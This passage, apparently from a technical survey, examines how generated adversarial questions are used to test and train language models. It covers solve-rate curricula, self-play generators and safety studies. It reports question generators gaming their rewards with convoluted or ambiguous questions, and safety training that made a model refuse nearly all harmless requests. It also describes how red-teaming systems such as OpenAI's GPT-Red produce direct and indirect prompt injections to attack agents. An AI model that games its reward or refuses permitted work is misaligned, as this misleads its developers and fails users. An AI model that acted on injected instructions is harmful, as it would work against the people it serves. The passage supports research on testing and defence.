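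Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can also differ between models, even when its overall accuracy is the same. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. But it reports success rates of 46% and 60%, because it misses more real successes on the first model and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

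The questions may also fail to test what the study is about. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in one widely used "harmful" set that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. A helpful answer would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten.

### What a report has to state

Many studies leave out the details a reader needs to spot these problems. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. A report of a failure rate on generated questions should state at least the following.

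| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Generator | Model and version, its instructions, how it was trained, and every term in its reward |
| Target used in training | Exact version and settings, and whether any of the models compared share its base |
| Query budget | Queries during training and testing, attempts per question, the rule for stopping, and any access to the target's weights or probabilities |
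| Judge | Definition of an error, instructions, version and threshold, whether it also supplied the training reward, and its error rates on each target |
| Question set | Number of questions, how the tester selected them from the generator's output, how many are near-copies, how many people confirmed as sound, and how they differ from real use |

The raw counts belong there too. Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures and found exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials for only one result. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, 4 of 328 test prompts drew a reply worse than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five replies to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of bad replies among the 1,640, so a reader can't work out how often a user who sent one of those four prompts would get a bad reply.

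## Choosing how hard the questions should be for training

A developer who has found a target model's errors may want to train the target on the questions that exposed them. With reinforcement learning, the questions with the highest failure rates are often the least useful, because the target can learn from a question only if it sometimes answers correctly.

### Why constant failure teaches nothing

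When a group-based method such as GRPO trains the target, each group consists of several attempts at one question. Like the generator, the target learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. With eight attempts per group and a solve rate of 2%, all eight fail $0.98^8$, or 85%, of the time. At a solve rate of 50%, all eight succeed or all eight fail less than 1% of the time.

The size of the update also depends on the mix of results. If a share $\hat p$ of the attempts succeed, each success beats the average by $1-\hat p$ and each failure falls short by $\hat p$. The average squared advantage is the variance of the rewards. Since every reward is 0 or 1 and so equals its own square, the variance is the average reward minus the square of that average:

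$$\hat p - \hat p^2 = \hat p\,(1-\hat p).$$

*R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) shows that the training signal from a question with solve rate $p$ averages $p(1-p)(1-1/N)$ for groups of $N$ attempts. The signal is greatest when the model solves the question half the time.

| Solve rate | Groups of eight with no signal | $p(1-p)$ | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0.020 | 8% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 0.109 | 44% |
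| 25% | 10% | 0.188 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.090 | 36% |

This waste can be severe. At the worst point of a training run described in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups gave no signal.

The exact curve depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that the total signal then follows $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is flatter. One success in eight attempts gives 66% of the maximum signal instead of 44%. Groups that always fail provide no signal only because the algorithm compares each attempt with its own group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) shows that with a fixed baseline, training on such a group still makes each wrong answer less likely. But if the reference answer is wrong, this makes the target less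 likely to answer correctly.

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving solve rates towards one half speeds up training. When a model solved a task in only one or two of eight attempts, they restarted it partway through a successful attempt. When it solved the task six or seven times, they restarted it partway through a failed one. On a benchmark of software repairs, a model with 14 billion parameters reached the ordinary method's best score in half the time, and one with 32 billion took about two thirds of the time. In three of the four models they trained, the best score hardly changed, so the method mainly made training faster. Zhu and colleagues caution that their derivation describes the signal in a single update and doesn't prove that every task in a curriculum should have a 50% solve rate.

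Supervised fine-tuning has no such requirement, because it gives the target a correct answer to learn from. This is why active learning could do well by choosing the examples with the highest loss. A developer with good worked answers can therefore train even on questions the target always fails. Without such answers, writing easier questions that lead up to the hard one may help. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a teacher model breaks a hard problem into parts, writes new variants of the parts, and combines these into problems the target solves some of the time.

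### Three objectives for the generator

A generator built for testing maximises the error rate, $1-p$. One built for training can aim for a solve rate near one half, for example with the reward $4p(1-p)$ from *TTSR* (2026), which is 1 at one half and 0 at both extremes. Or it can maximise the expected learning gain,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,J(\theta_x) - J(\theta)\,\big],$$

where $J$ is the target's score on a fixed set of problems, $\theta$ is its parameters now, and $\theta_x$ is its parameters after training on the generated questions $x$.

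The table compares the three on different kinds of date question, assuming group-based training.

| Question | Solve rate | Maximum error | Near one half | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, but too hard | 0% | 1 | 0 | None |
| Sound, solved half the time | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | Probably positive |
| Wrong reference answer | 0% | 1 | 0 | None |
| Missing year, so two answers fit | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | None or negative |

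Aiming for a success rate of one half discourages most of the wrong reference answers that a generator tends to collect when it maximises errors. But it still gives full reward to an ambiguous question like "How many days after 27 February is 2 March?" if the target answers 3 half the time and 4 the other half. If the reference answer is 4, training on this question only teaches the target to assume a leap year. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the related criticism that a model's uncertainty about a question is a poor guide to whether the question will help teach it to use tools.

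Learning gain measures what the developer wants directly. The idea is older than its use with language models. *Learning with AMIGo* (2020) rewarded a teacher for setting goals that a student could reach only with some effort, and *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) rewarded a teacher for the student's measured progress. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, used a language model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy wrote problems, the student copy trained on them, and the teacher's reward was the student's improvement on mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. (A problem with a 1% solve rate would pass that test 28% of the time, so some of these may have been only nearly impossible.)

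This reward worked better than earlier ones based on the model's own behaviour, without their instability and loss of variety. Sundaram and colleagues also found that clear, well-structured questions mattered more for learning than correct answers. That finding doesn't extend to testing, where a wrong reference answer makes the measured failure rate inaccurate.

The main drawback is the compute required, since each reward involves training a copy of the target. The result also depends on how the developer measures learning. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains models as tutors, finds that the measure determines whether the reward favours teaching a student or just telling them the answer. A question generator could similarly raise the score by writing near-copies of the problems in $J$, so the developer needs a separate set of problems to check the gain.

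Choosing questions that maximize the target's errors therefore suits a search for failures, and aiming for a solve rate near one half suits routine training when the judge is reliable. Choosing questions by learning gain is worth the extra work when the target can't make progress on a particular set of problems.

### Models that write their own training questions

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a small model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model wrote questions as the proposer and answered them as the solver. For mathematics, the solver answered each question four times, and the most common answer became the reference. The proposer earned a reward of 1 only if at least two answers agreed but not all four did.

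The table shows accuracy on separate test questions. In the second row, the solver's reward depended only on putting its answer in the right format.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Format reward only | 82.6% | 55.3% | – |
| Proposer never updated | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Proposer updated every five steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

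Most of the improvement in multiplication came without training the proposer, and most of the improvement in linear equations came with the format reward. The case for training the proposer is strongest in programming, where it added almost five points. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are based on the best test accuracy reached at any time in 100 training steps.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two separate copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. If $\hat p$ is the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

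$$1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big|,$$

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. The Solver then trains only on questions where between three and seven of ten answers agree. The two models take turns training for several rounds.

R-Zero raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.5 on general reasoning. Most of the mathematics gain came in the first round, which brought the average to 48.1. The average was 49.1 after the third round and fell to 46.5 after the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after one round. Using one model for both roles also led to an earlier decline.

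### When the models vote on the answers

Both systems take the target's most common answer as correct. Suppose the target answers "3" in six of ten attempts at "How many days after 27 February 2024 is 2 March 2024?" and the correct answer, "4", in the other four. The vote makes 3 the reference answer. With $\hat p = 0.6$, the Challenger earns a reward of 0.8 and the question passes R-Zero's filter. Training then rewards the target for leaving out the leap day, and the question looks solved once the target gives the wrong answer every time.

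Selecting for intermediate difficulty makes this worse. A vote is usually most reliable on questions where nearly all the answers agree, but those questions give little training signal. R-Zero's filter therefore drops them and keeps questions on which the vote is less reliable.

Huang and colleagues found that the vote in R-Zero became less accurate as training went on. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, it was right on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A check with Gemini gave 71% in the first round, 49% in the third and 42% in the fourth. The Solver from the first round scored 59% on first-round questions and 47% on third-round questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder, though an increase in unclear questions could also lower the Solver's score.

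Wrong votes may not fully explain why performance fell. The smallest model began to decline when 71% of its votes were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes that output less varied and amplifies the model's biases.

Training can reinforce a mistake even when bad questions are in the minority. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the proposer generated the arithmetic problem $384 \div (52 \times 2) + 7^3 - 111$. The solver rounded the quotient, 3.69, down to 3 and answered 235, although the correct answer is about 235.69. If most attempts round down, the majority vote rewards the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct errors the model makes consistently.

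*Absolute Zero* (2025) checks answers to coding problems by running programs instead of voting. This works only if the expected outputs are right. In the programming version of *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the proposer wrote five expected outputs for each problem and earned its reward when the solver passed some tests but not all. If one of the five is wrong, a correct program fails that test and passes the other four, so the proposer's mistake earns it the full reward.

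### Exact checking does not make a question useful

A generator can exploit the solve-rate reward even when the checker makes no mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every proof. For each of 3,323 theorems that the solver had not yet proved, the generator wrote an easier related problem. It received no reward if all the solver's attempts failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, its reward rose with difficulty. The Guide, a copy of the original model, scored how relevant and clearly stated the problem was, and the final reward was the difficulty reward multiplied by this score.

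Without the Guide, the generator learned to write long, convoluted theorems. Over 80% had conclusions joined by "or", which made them artificially difficult and didn't help the solver with the original theorems. With the Guide, the problems stayed close to the originals in style. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer comparison, and Bailey and colleagues estimate that their method would eventually prove 7% more theorems than that.

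### Predicting difficulty instead of measuring it

Measuring a solve rate takes several attempts at every candidate question, and one attempt at a software task can last tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe PROPEL, which replaces these attempts with a prediction. They first had a generator write a pool of tasks and ran the target eight times on each. They then fed each task to a frozen copy of the generator and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the copy's internal activations whether the target had solved the task one to three times in eight. When they trained the generator, they used the probe's score as the reward for valid tasks and penalized invalid ones.

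The chosen range is below one half, which makes sense if a question is more useful when the target has more left to learn from it. A rough model multiplies the signal, $p(1-p)$, by the room for improvement, $1-p$. The product, $p(1-p)^2$, is highest at $p = 1/3$.

On code puzzles, PROPEL raised the share of generated tasks in the target range from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter target and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. For a much larger model repairing bugs in unfamiliar software, where the range was one or two successes in three attempts, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%. PROPEL needed about 22,600 attempts by the 3-billion-parameter target, all before the generator's training began. Training the generator against the live target took about 53,700 attempts and reached only 14.0%. The probes steered the generator successfully even though their predictions were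 weak, scoring 59% to 66% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

It also steered the generator into a narrow set of topics. About 74% of the code puzzles written for the smaller target were about sorting, while the most common topic before training accounted for only 32%. Using two probes and counting the lower score reduced the most common topic's share only to 69%. Wolf and colleagues judged the tasks by their solve rates, not by what a target learned from them. A target would probably learn less from a set dominated by sorting than the 20.0% suggests. The probe also predicts difficulty for a fixed target, so a developer would have to retrain it as the target improves.

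### Questions that only one of two models can solve

*Ask-E* calls a question calibrated if exactly one of two solver models gets it right, instead of defining the right difficulty by a single solve rate. The generator, called the asker, first gives both solvers several practice questions and reads summaries of their replies, then writes a final question. On the benchmark, a third model supplies the reference answer and must give the same answer three times. The best asker tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a calibrated question in 44.9% of sessions. It did worst when both solvers were strong, because the question then had to be hard enough that one solver failed but not so hard that both did.

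The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter asker, using only solvers no better than itself. Its calibration improved in all three runs, and so did some of its mathematics scores, though it never received a reward for a correct answer. Its average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 57.2% on one 30-question exam, rose by about one point on two other tests, and fell by 0.7 points on a fourth. The three-point gain on the 30-question exam amounts to about one question, so these results are weak evidence that learning to ask questions makes a model better at answering them.

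The reward was 1 for a calibrated question, 0.2 for one that was too easy and −0.2 for one that was too hard. Scoring too-hard questions below too-easy ones may have helped by discouraging unclear questions, since neither solver is likely to match the reference answer when a question has many possible readings. Alternatively, it may have helped by correcting the more common mistake, because Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to write questions that were too hard when both solvers were small, and the training used only small solvers.

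Nor would this reward deter every unclear question. Suppose a question has two equally natural readings, and each solver and the model that supplies the reference answer pick one at random. Exactly one solver matches the reference half the time, both match a quarter of the time, and neither does a quarter of the time. The average reward is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.2 - 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.5,$$

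which is more than an honest asker would earn if it wrote a calibrated question 30% of the time and otherwise erred equally in both directions. The benchmark would reject three quarters of these questions, because the three reference answers would disagree. In training, the asker's own model answered just once, so no such check applied. Fewer than 1% of benchmark sessions failed the check, which suggests that such questions are rare at first, but a trainer should repeat it on samples from the trained asker.

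### When maximum error is still the right aim

People testing for rare harmful behaviour usually want to know whether any reasonable prompt can produce it. Suppose three prompts make the target model give dangerous instructions 1%, 50% and 100% of the time. If $p$ is this rate, a reward of $4p(1-p)$ gives the prompts 0.04, 1 and 0, so the generator would learn to avoid the prompt that always works. Maximising errors ranks that prompt first, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to release the model.

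One search can serve both aims if the developer checks that the questions are sound and then sorts them by how often the target solves them. Questions the target sometimes solves can go into reinforcement learning, while those it fails every time go into the test report. After each round of training, the developer can give the target a few more attempts at the failed questions to see whether any have become learnable.

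## Whether training on the hard questions improves the model elsewhere

Suppose a target model fails 60% of a generator's questions. Its developer trains it on 10,000 of them, with correct answers, and it then fails only 5% of the generator's new questions. This improvement doesn't show that the model is better at dates or more reliable in general, because the new questions come from the same narrow source as the training questions.

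### Four tests of improvement

Four tests can show how far an improvement reaches.

| Test | Source of the questions |
|---|---|
| Same generator | New questions from the generator that wrote the training questions |
| Different generator | A generator with another starting model or training method |
| Human adversaries | People who try to make the trained model fail and can react to its replies |
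| Real use | A random sample from the natural distribution |

A model that passes one of these tests may still fail the next. If the generator wrote mostly leap-day questions, the target may have learned only to count 29 February, which is enough to pass the same-generator test. A different generator may have written mostly time-zone questions, where counting 29 February doesn't help. A person who notices that the model now handles both can ask about something neither generator covered.

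A model that does well against hostile people won't necessarily improve in real use either, because those people avoid the easy questions that make up most of that use. In the earlier two-group example, fixing every rare failure lowered the real failure rate only from 0.15% to 0.10%. If the same training raised the failure rate on common questions from 0.1% to 0.15%, the gain would disappear.

This loss of an earlier ability is called *forgetting*. A target trained on leap-day questions might start adding a day to February 2023, which would show up in a test on ordinary date questions. It might also get worse at writing essays because the training contained none, and detecting that would require a test on something other than dates.

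Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. The usual check is to ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested an existing defence called LLM-LAT on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The defence would look excellent if judged only by attack success rate, because it stopped almost all harmful replies, but the share of harmless questions that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

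### Synthetic questions for reading comprehension

Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, ran an early version of several of these tests. Their target models answered questions by picking out words from a passage. The researchers trained a language model on 30,000 questions that people had written to fool three earlier models, along with 10,000 ordinary questions, then had it write new questions for other answers and passages. This generator only imitated people who had looked for errors, and got no reward when the target made one.

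Bartolo and colleagues then used six reading models to check the reference answers. If at least five models gave the intended answer, the question stayed unchanged. If at least two agreed on another answer, that answer became the reference. They discarded questions on which no two models agreed. This filter favours questions that existing models can already answer, so many of the training questions were probably not very hard.

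The table compares three versions of the same target. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The adversarial score is an average over three sets of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models.

| Training data | Adversarial questions | SearchQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Fooled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
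| Human-written only | 63.9 | 25.5 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 17.6% |
| Plus 315,000 synthetic | 67.4 | 29.5 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 8.8% |
| Plus 1.8 million synthetic | 67.6 | 34.3 | 65.5 | 68.8 | 12.3% |

The paper's summary reports two results from different versions of the model. The version trained on the larger set gained 3.7 points on the adversarial questions, while the one trained on the smaller set halved the rate at which people fooled the model, to 8.8%.

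The adversarial score is closest to a same-generator test, because the generator had learned to imitate questions of this type. The last column comes from a test with human adversaries. Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned paid workers to a model, without telling them which one, and offered a bonus for each question that fooled it. An expert checked every apparent success. The two versions with synthetic data scored about equally on the adversarial questions, but people fooled the larger one noticeably more often, so the adversarial score would not have predicted this difference.

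Bartolo and colleagues also tested the models on twelve other reading datasets and found improvements on nine. These datasets are the study's closest test of real use, but most of them don't sample what users ask. Scores hardly changed on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and fell by more than five points on TriviaQA with the larger training set.

The main comparison has no control with an equal number of ordinary synthetic questions, so some of the gain may come from more training. In a smaller experiment that partly addresses this, Bartolo and colleagues trained models on about 88,000 synthetic questions alone, from generators that had learned from different material. When the generator had learned from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, the resulting model scored higher on every test set, including ordinary questions (84.7, up from 82.6). However, that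 generator had also seen four times as many examples. When the generator had learned only from adversarial questions, the resulting model did worse on ordinary ones, scoring 80.1.

### Why two studies of human-written questions disagree

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups that wrote reading comprehension questions. One group tried to fool a model called BERT and another tried to fool one called ELECTRA. The third group, the missing control, wrote ordinary questions with no model to fool. All three groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay, and workers in the first two also earned 15 cents each time they fooled the model.

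From this material, the researchers built training sets of 11,300 questions each. For example, if two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, the first set received those two, the second received two chosen at random from all five, and the third received two ordinary questions about the same passage. The table shows how often a model called RoBERTa gave exactly the reference answer after training on each set.

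| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random attempts to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| Natural Questions | 41.6% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| BioASQ | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions, including those in DROP, whose writers had also tried to fool a model. On most other datasets, it worked less well than training on ordinary questions. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of twelve outside datasets, and by more than ten points on six of them.

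Training on random attempts usually worked better than training on successful ones. Selecting only successes may narrow the range of questions. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT, probably because workers noticed that BERT was good at finding dates. The successful attempts may also include more faulty questions, since a faulty question can make the model appear to be wrong. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

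Adding the new questions to the original training data reduced the damage but did not always remove it. RoBERTa scored 39.7% on SearchQA after training on 23,100 original questions. Adding questions that had fooled BERT lowered this to 28.2%, while adding ordinary questions instead lowered it to 36.0%. About a third of the 11.5-point loss therefore also occurred with ordinary questions, so the whole loss can't be attributed to using questions that had fooled BERT.

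After the Quizbowl study, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when people keep writing trick questions for many rounds, in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. In their task, a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement follows from it. Three groups of workers wrote statements about ten paragraphs. One group had no model to fool, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds, and at least three other people checked every label.

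The final test used about 980 statements that researchers had written without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the best results. By round 20, the model trained on statements from the group with the changing opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%.

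The changing model probably helped because workers couldn't keep reusing the same tricks. A worker who found that the first model mishandled "at least" could earn bonuses with that phrase only until retraining corrected the error. Workers fooled the fixed model at about the same rate throughout the 20 rounds, but their success rate against the changing model fell. The statements written against the changing model also had the most varied wording and the most complex grammar.

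These results conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data against fixed models, and in the early rounds of the later study, training on ordinary data also gave better results. The later study also had about 700 training statements per paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues had three questions per passage. Quantity alone seems to matter, because by round 20 even statements written against the fixed model gave better results than ordinary ones.

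The studies also used different tests. The 26% improvement was on new statements about the same ten paragraphs. When Wallace and colleagues tested on two outside datasets, all three kinds of training data barely changed the model's performance. Neither study therefore gives much reason to expect improvement on unfamiliar material, but both suggest that adversarial training can improve a model's handling of ordinary questions within a subject the training covers thoroughly.

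The data were also somewhat specific to the model that the workers had tried to fool. A newer model, ALBERT, reached 83.1% when trained on ordinary statements and 85.8% when trained on those written against the changing opponent. That 2.7-point lead is about half the original model's.

### GPT-Red

Neither study used a trained generator. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one that the company trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training. GPT-Red writes both indirect and direct prompt injections. Indirect injections, described earlier, are hidden in material that an AI agent reads. In direct injections, the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

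OpenAI trained GPT-Red at the same time as a varied group of defender models. For each practice scenario, OpenAI specified what GPT-Red could control and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure. A defender earned one for resisting the attack while still completing its original task, so it could not win by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, attacks that had worked stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find others, much as the workers did against a changing opponent.

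OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the generator had done the same for every production model since GPT-5.3.

OpenAI tested the strength of its generator, GPT-Red, on scenarios recreated from an earlier contest, none of which it had seen in training. Human testers and GPT-Red each tried to attack an agent running on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the people in 13%. This result shows that the generator's skill carries over to new scenarios. It doesn't show whether training on its attacks improves a model, because GPT-5.1 is older than any model trained that way. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made, which can greatly change such a comparison.

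Other figures do concern the trained model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Result | Which test it answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red succeeds in 84% of scenarios, people in 13% | None, since it measures the generator against an older model |
| Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks | Same generator |
| A class of attacks found by an early GPT-Red falls from over 95% success on GPT-5.1 to under 10% on Sol | Same generator, in an earlier version |
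| Sol has six times fewer failures on the hardest direct benchmark than the best model of four months before | Same or different generator, depending on who wrote the attacks |
| Sol resists over 97% of attacks on several indirect benchmarks | Same or different generator, for the same reason |
| Normal capabilities are unaffected | Real use, in part |

The 0.05% attack success rate is impressive, and OpenAI measured it in scenarios held out of training. But this was the easiest of the four tests, because Sol had trained on attacks from the same generator. The rate is also per attempt, so an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

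According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported in an August update that indirect attacks still succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times the rate for GPT-Red's direct attacks. TechRepublic cautions that these rates describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model can appear safer just by refusing more or doing less. It reports no loss on tests of general capabilities or on tasks designed to detect excessive refusal, but the announcement gives no numbers for either. OpenAI also says in the model's system card that Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than before and can get in the way of harmless users. Those safeguards are separate from the training with GPT-Red, so to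 measure how the training affected refusals, a tester would have to compare versions of the model with and without that training, under identical safeguards.

The announcement includes no results for human adversaries against GPT-5.6 and no failure rate from real traffic. The evidence is therefore strong for improvement against GPT-Red and weaker for improvement against anything else.

### Training the generator and the target together

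A low failure rate against the generator used in training may not last if that generator keeps learning. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SEAS*. They trained a generator to draw harmful replies from a target model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with no safety training. After each of three rounds, they updated the generator towards the attacks that had worked and the target towards its own safe replies. They then tested every version of the generator against every version of the target. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

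| | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 55% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Generator after round 1 | 88% | 59% | 15% | 7% |
| Generator after round 2 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 25% |
| Generator after round 3 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 74% |

The target's failure rate against the original generator fell from 55% to 3%. Against the final generator, the final target failed 74% of the time, while the original target failed 95% of the time, so the target had improved. The 74% is higher than the initial 55% because the generator improved faster than the target. Reporting only the 3% or only the 74% would be misleading.

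The training also lowered the target's failure rate on two outside collections of harmful prompts, from 25% to 5% on one and from 20% to 2.5% on the other. The target did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests, and on 300 harmless prompts written in the style of attacks, it refused less often as training went on.

Diao and colleagues had mixed ordinary conversations into the training, so they also trained a version of the model on those alone. That version was no safer than the original, which suggests that the attacks were responsible for the gain in safety. On one general test, however, the original target scored 4.6, the final one 13.3 and the version with only ordinary data 13.4. The adversarial training therefore gets no credit for that improvement. (The control is imperfect, because it used a different training method.)

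Liu and colleagues used one model for both roles and offer a theoretical argument for joint training. Let $r(x,y)$ be the judge's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, from −1 for a harmful reply to 1 for a safe and helpful one, with 0 for a refusal. The generator $G$ tries to lower the average score, and the target $f$ tries to raise it:

$$\min_G \max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G,\; y\sim f(x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

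Suppose training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the generator nor the target can do better by changing alone. The target could refuse everything and score 0, so its average must be at least 0. If some prompt led to a reply that scored below 0, the generator could switch to that prompt and push the average below 0. So no prompt leads to a reply that scores below 0 at equilibrium.

The argument holds only if the generator can find every prompt, which no real generator can do, and "safe" means only what the judge scores as safe. A target that refuses everything would also count as safe. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues made half of the starting prompts harmless and reduced the target's reward when it refused them.

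They compared joint training to training only the target on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column shows the share of ordinary requests on which an automatic judge preferred the Qwen model's reply to GPT-4o's.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
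| Target only | 51.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Joint | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Target only, with ordinary data | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Joint, with ordinary data | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Forgetting can lower the quality of a model's replies without making it refuse harmless requests. After joint training without ordinary data, the model still answered such requests, but the quality of its replies had dropped sharply, which a test for refusals would not have shown. Mixing in 30,000 ordinary examples restored the quality but made the model somewhat less safe. The drop was almost as large when the researchers trained only the target, so the narrow training material probably caused it, not the joint training.

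The difference between 50.5% and 37.2% is good evidence for letting the generator adapt, since both versions had the same ordinary data. However, joint training took up to 48% more time when the researchers left out the ordinary data. The disguised requests also came from the same collection as the starting prompts, so they are closer to the training material than an independent attacker's requests would be.

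### Attackers the target had not met

Liu and colleagues also tested attacks from different generators, using three existing methods. The success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR, which rewrites its request after each refusal, and from 17.0% to 10.5% for AutoDAN, which searches for effective wording. It fell only from 76% to 66% for X-Teaming, in which several models plan an attack over a whole conversation. X-Teaming still succeeded 80% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model.

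*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its target trained only on attacks from one generator, but training also reduced the harm caused by five unrelated attack methods by an average of 43.2% on a standard harm score. PAIR's score fell by only 20% to 28%. The paper attributes this to the fact that PAIR reacts to refusals, while the target had trained on single messages. On one set of requests, the score for attacks that translate the request into another language rose slightly after training, from 0.040 to 0.115.

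The trained model refused none of 100 harmless prompts, but by the rule of three its true refusal rate could be as high as about 3%. The prompts were also ordinary instructions, which are much easier to recognise as harmless than a question about killing a Python process.

*CoDeL* (2026) tested a jointly trained defender against two new sets of prompt injection attacks, without further training. Both sets adapt to the defence they are attacking, which makes this a harder test than replaying old attacks. AutoDojo attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against this defender, compared with 18.9% against the best rival defence. Attacks from the other set succeeded against the defender 12.4% of the time. However, both sets build on AgentDojo, the collection of tasks used to train the defender, so it faced new attacks in a familiar setting.

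Joint training can therefore help the target against attackers not used in training. The gains are usually smaller than against the original generator, and are least reliable when the attacker changes something that stayed constant in training, such as the language or the number of messages.

### How to design a transfer test

A developer can run all four tests on the same set of models. The essential comparison is between two copies of the target, one trained on the generator's questions and the other on the same number of ordinary questions, with the same answer checks and the same number of training steps. Comparing each copy with the original target shows whether the extra training made it worse at anything.

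For a fair comparison, the hard and ordinary questions should have similar solve rates, ideally near one half for group-based reinforcement learning. A fair comparison also holds cost equal. Wallace and colleagues found that each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, and a trained generator adds the cost of its own training. If the money spent on the hard questions would buy three times as many ordinary ones, a third copy of the target should train on that larger set.

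Before training, the developer sorts the known failures into types and withholds some types completely. For example, the target could train on leap days and unit conversions while all questions about time zones are kept for the test. The developer should check the types by changing one feature of a question and asking it again, as described earlier, because sorting by wording isn't enough.

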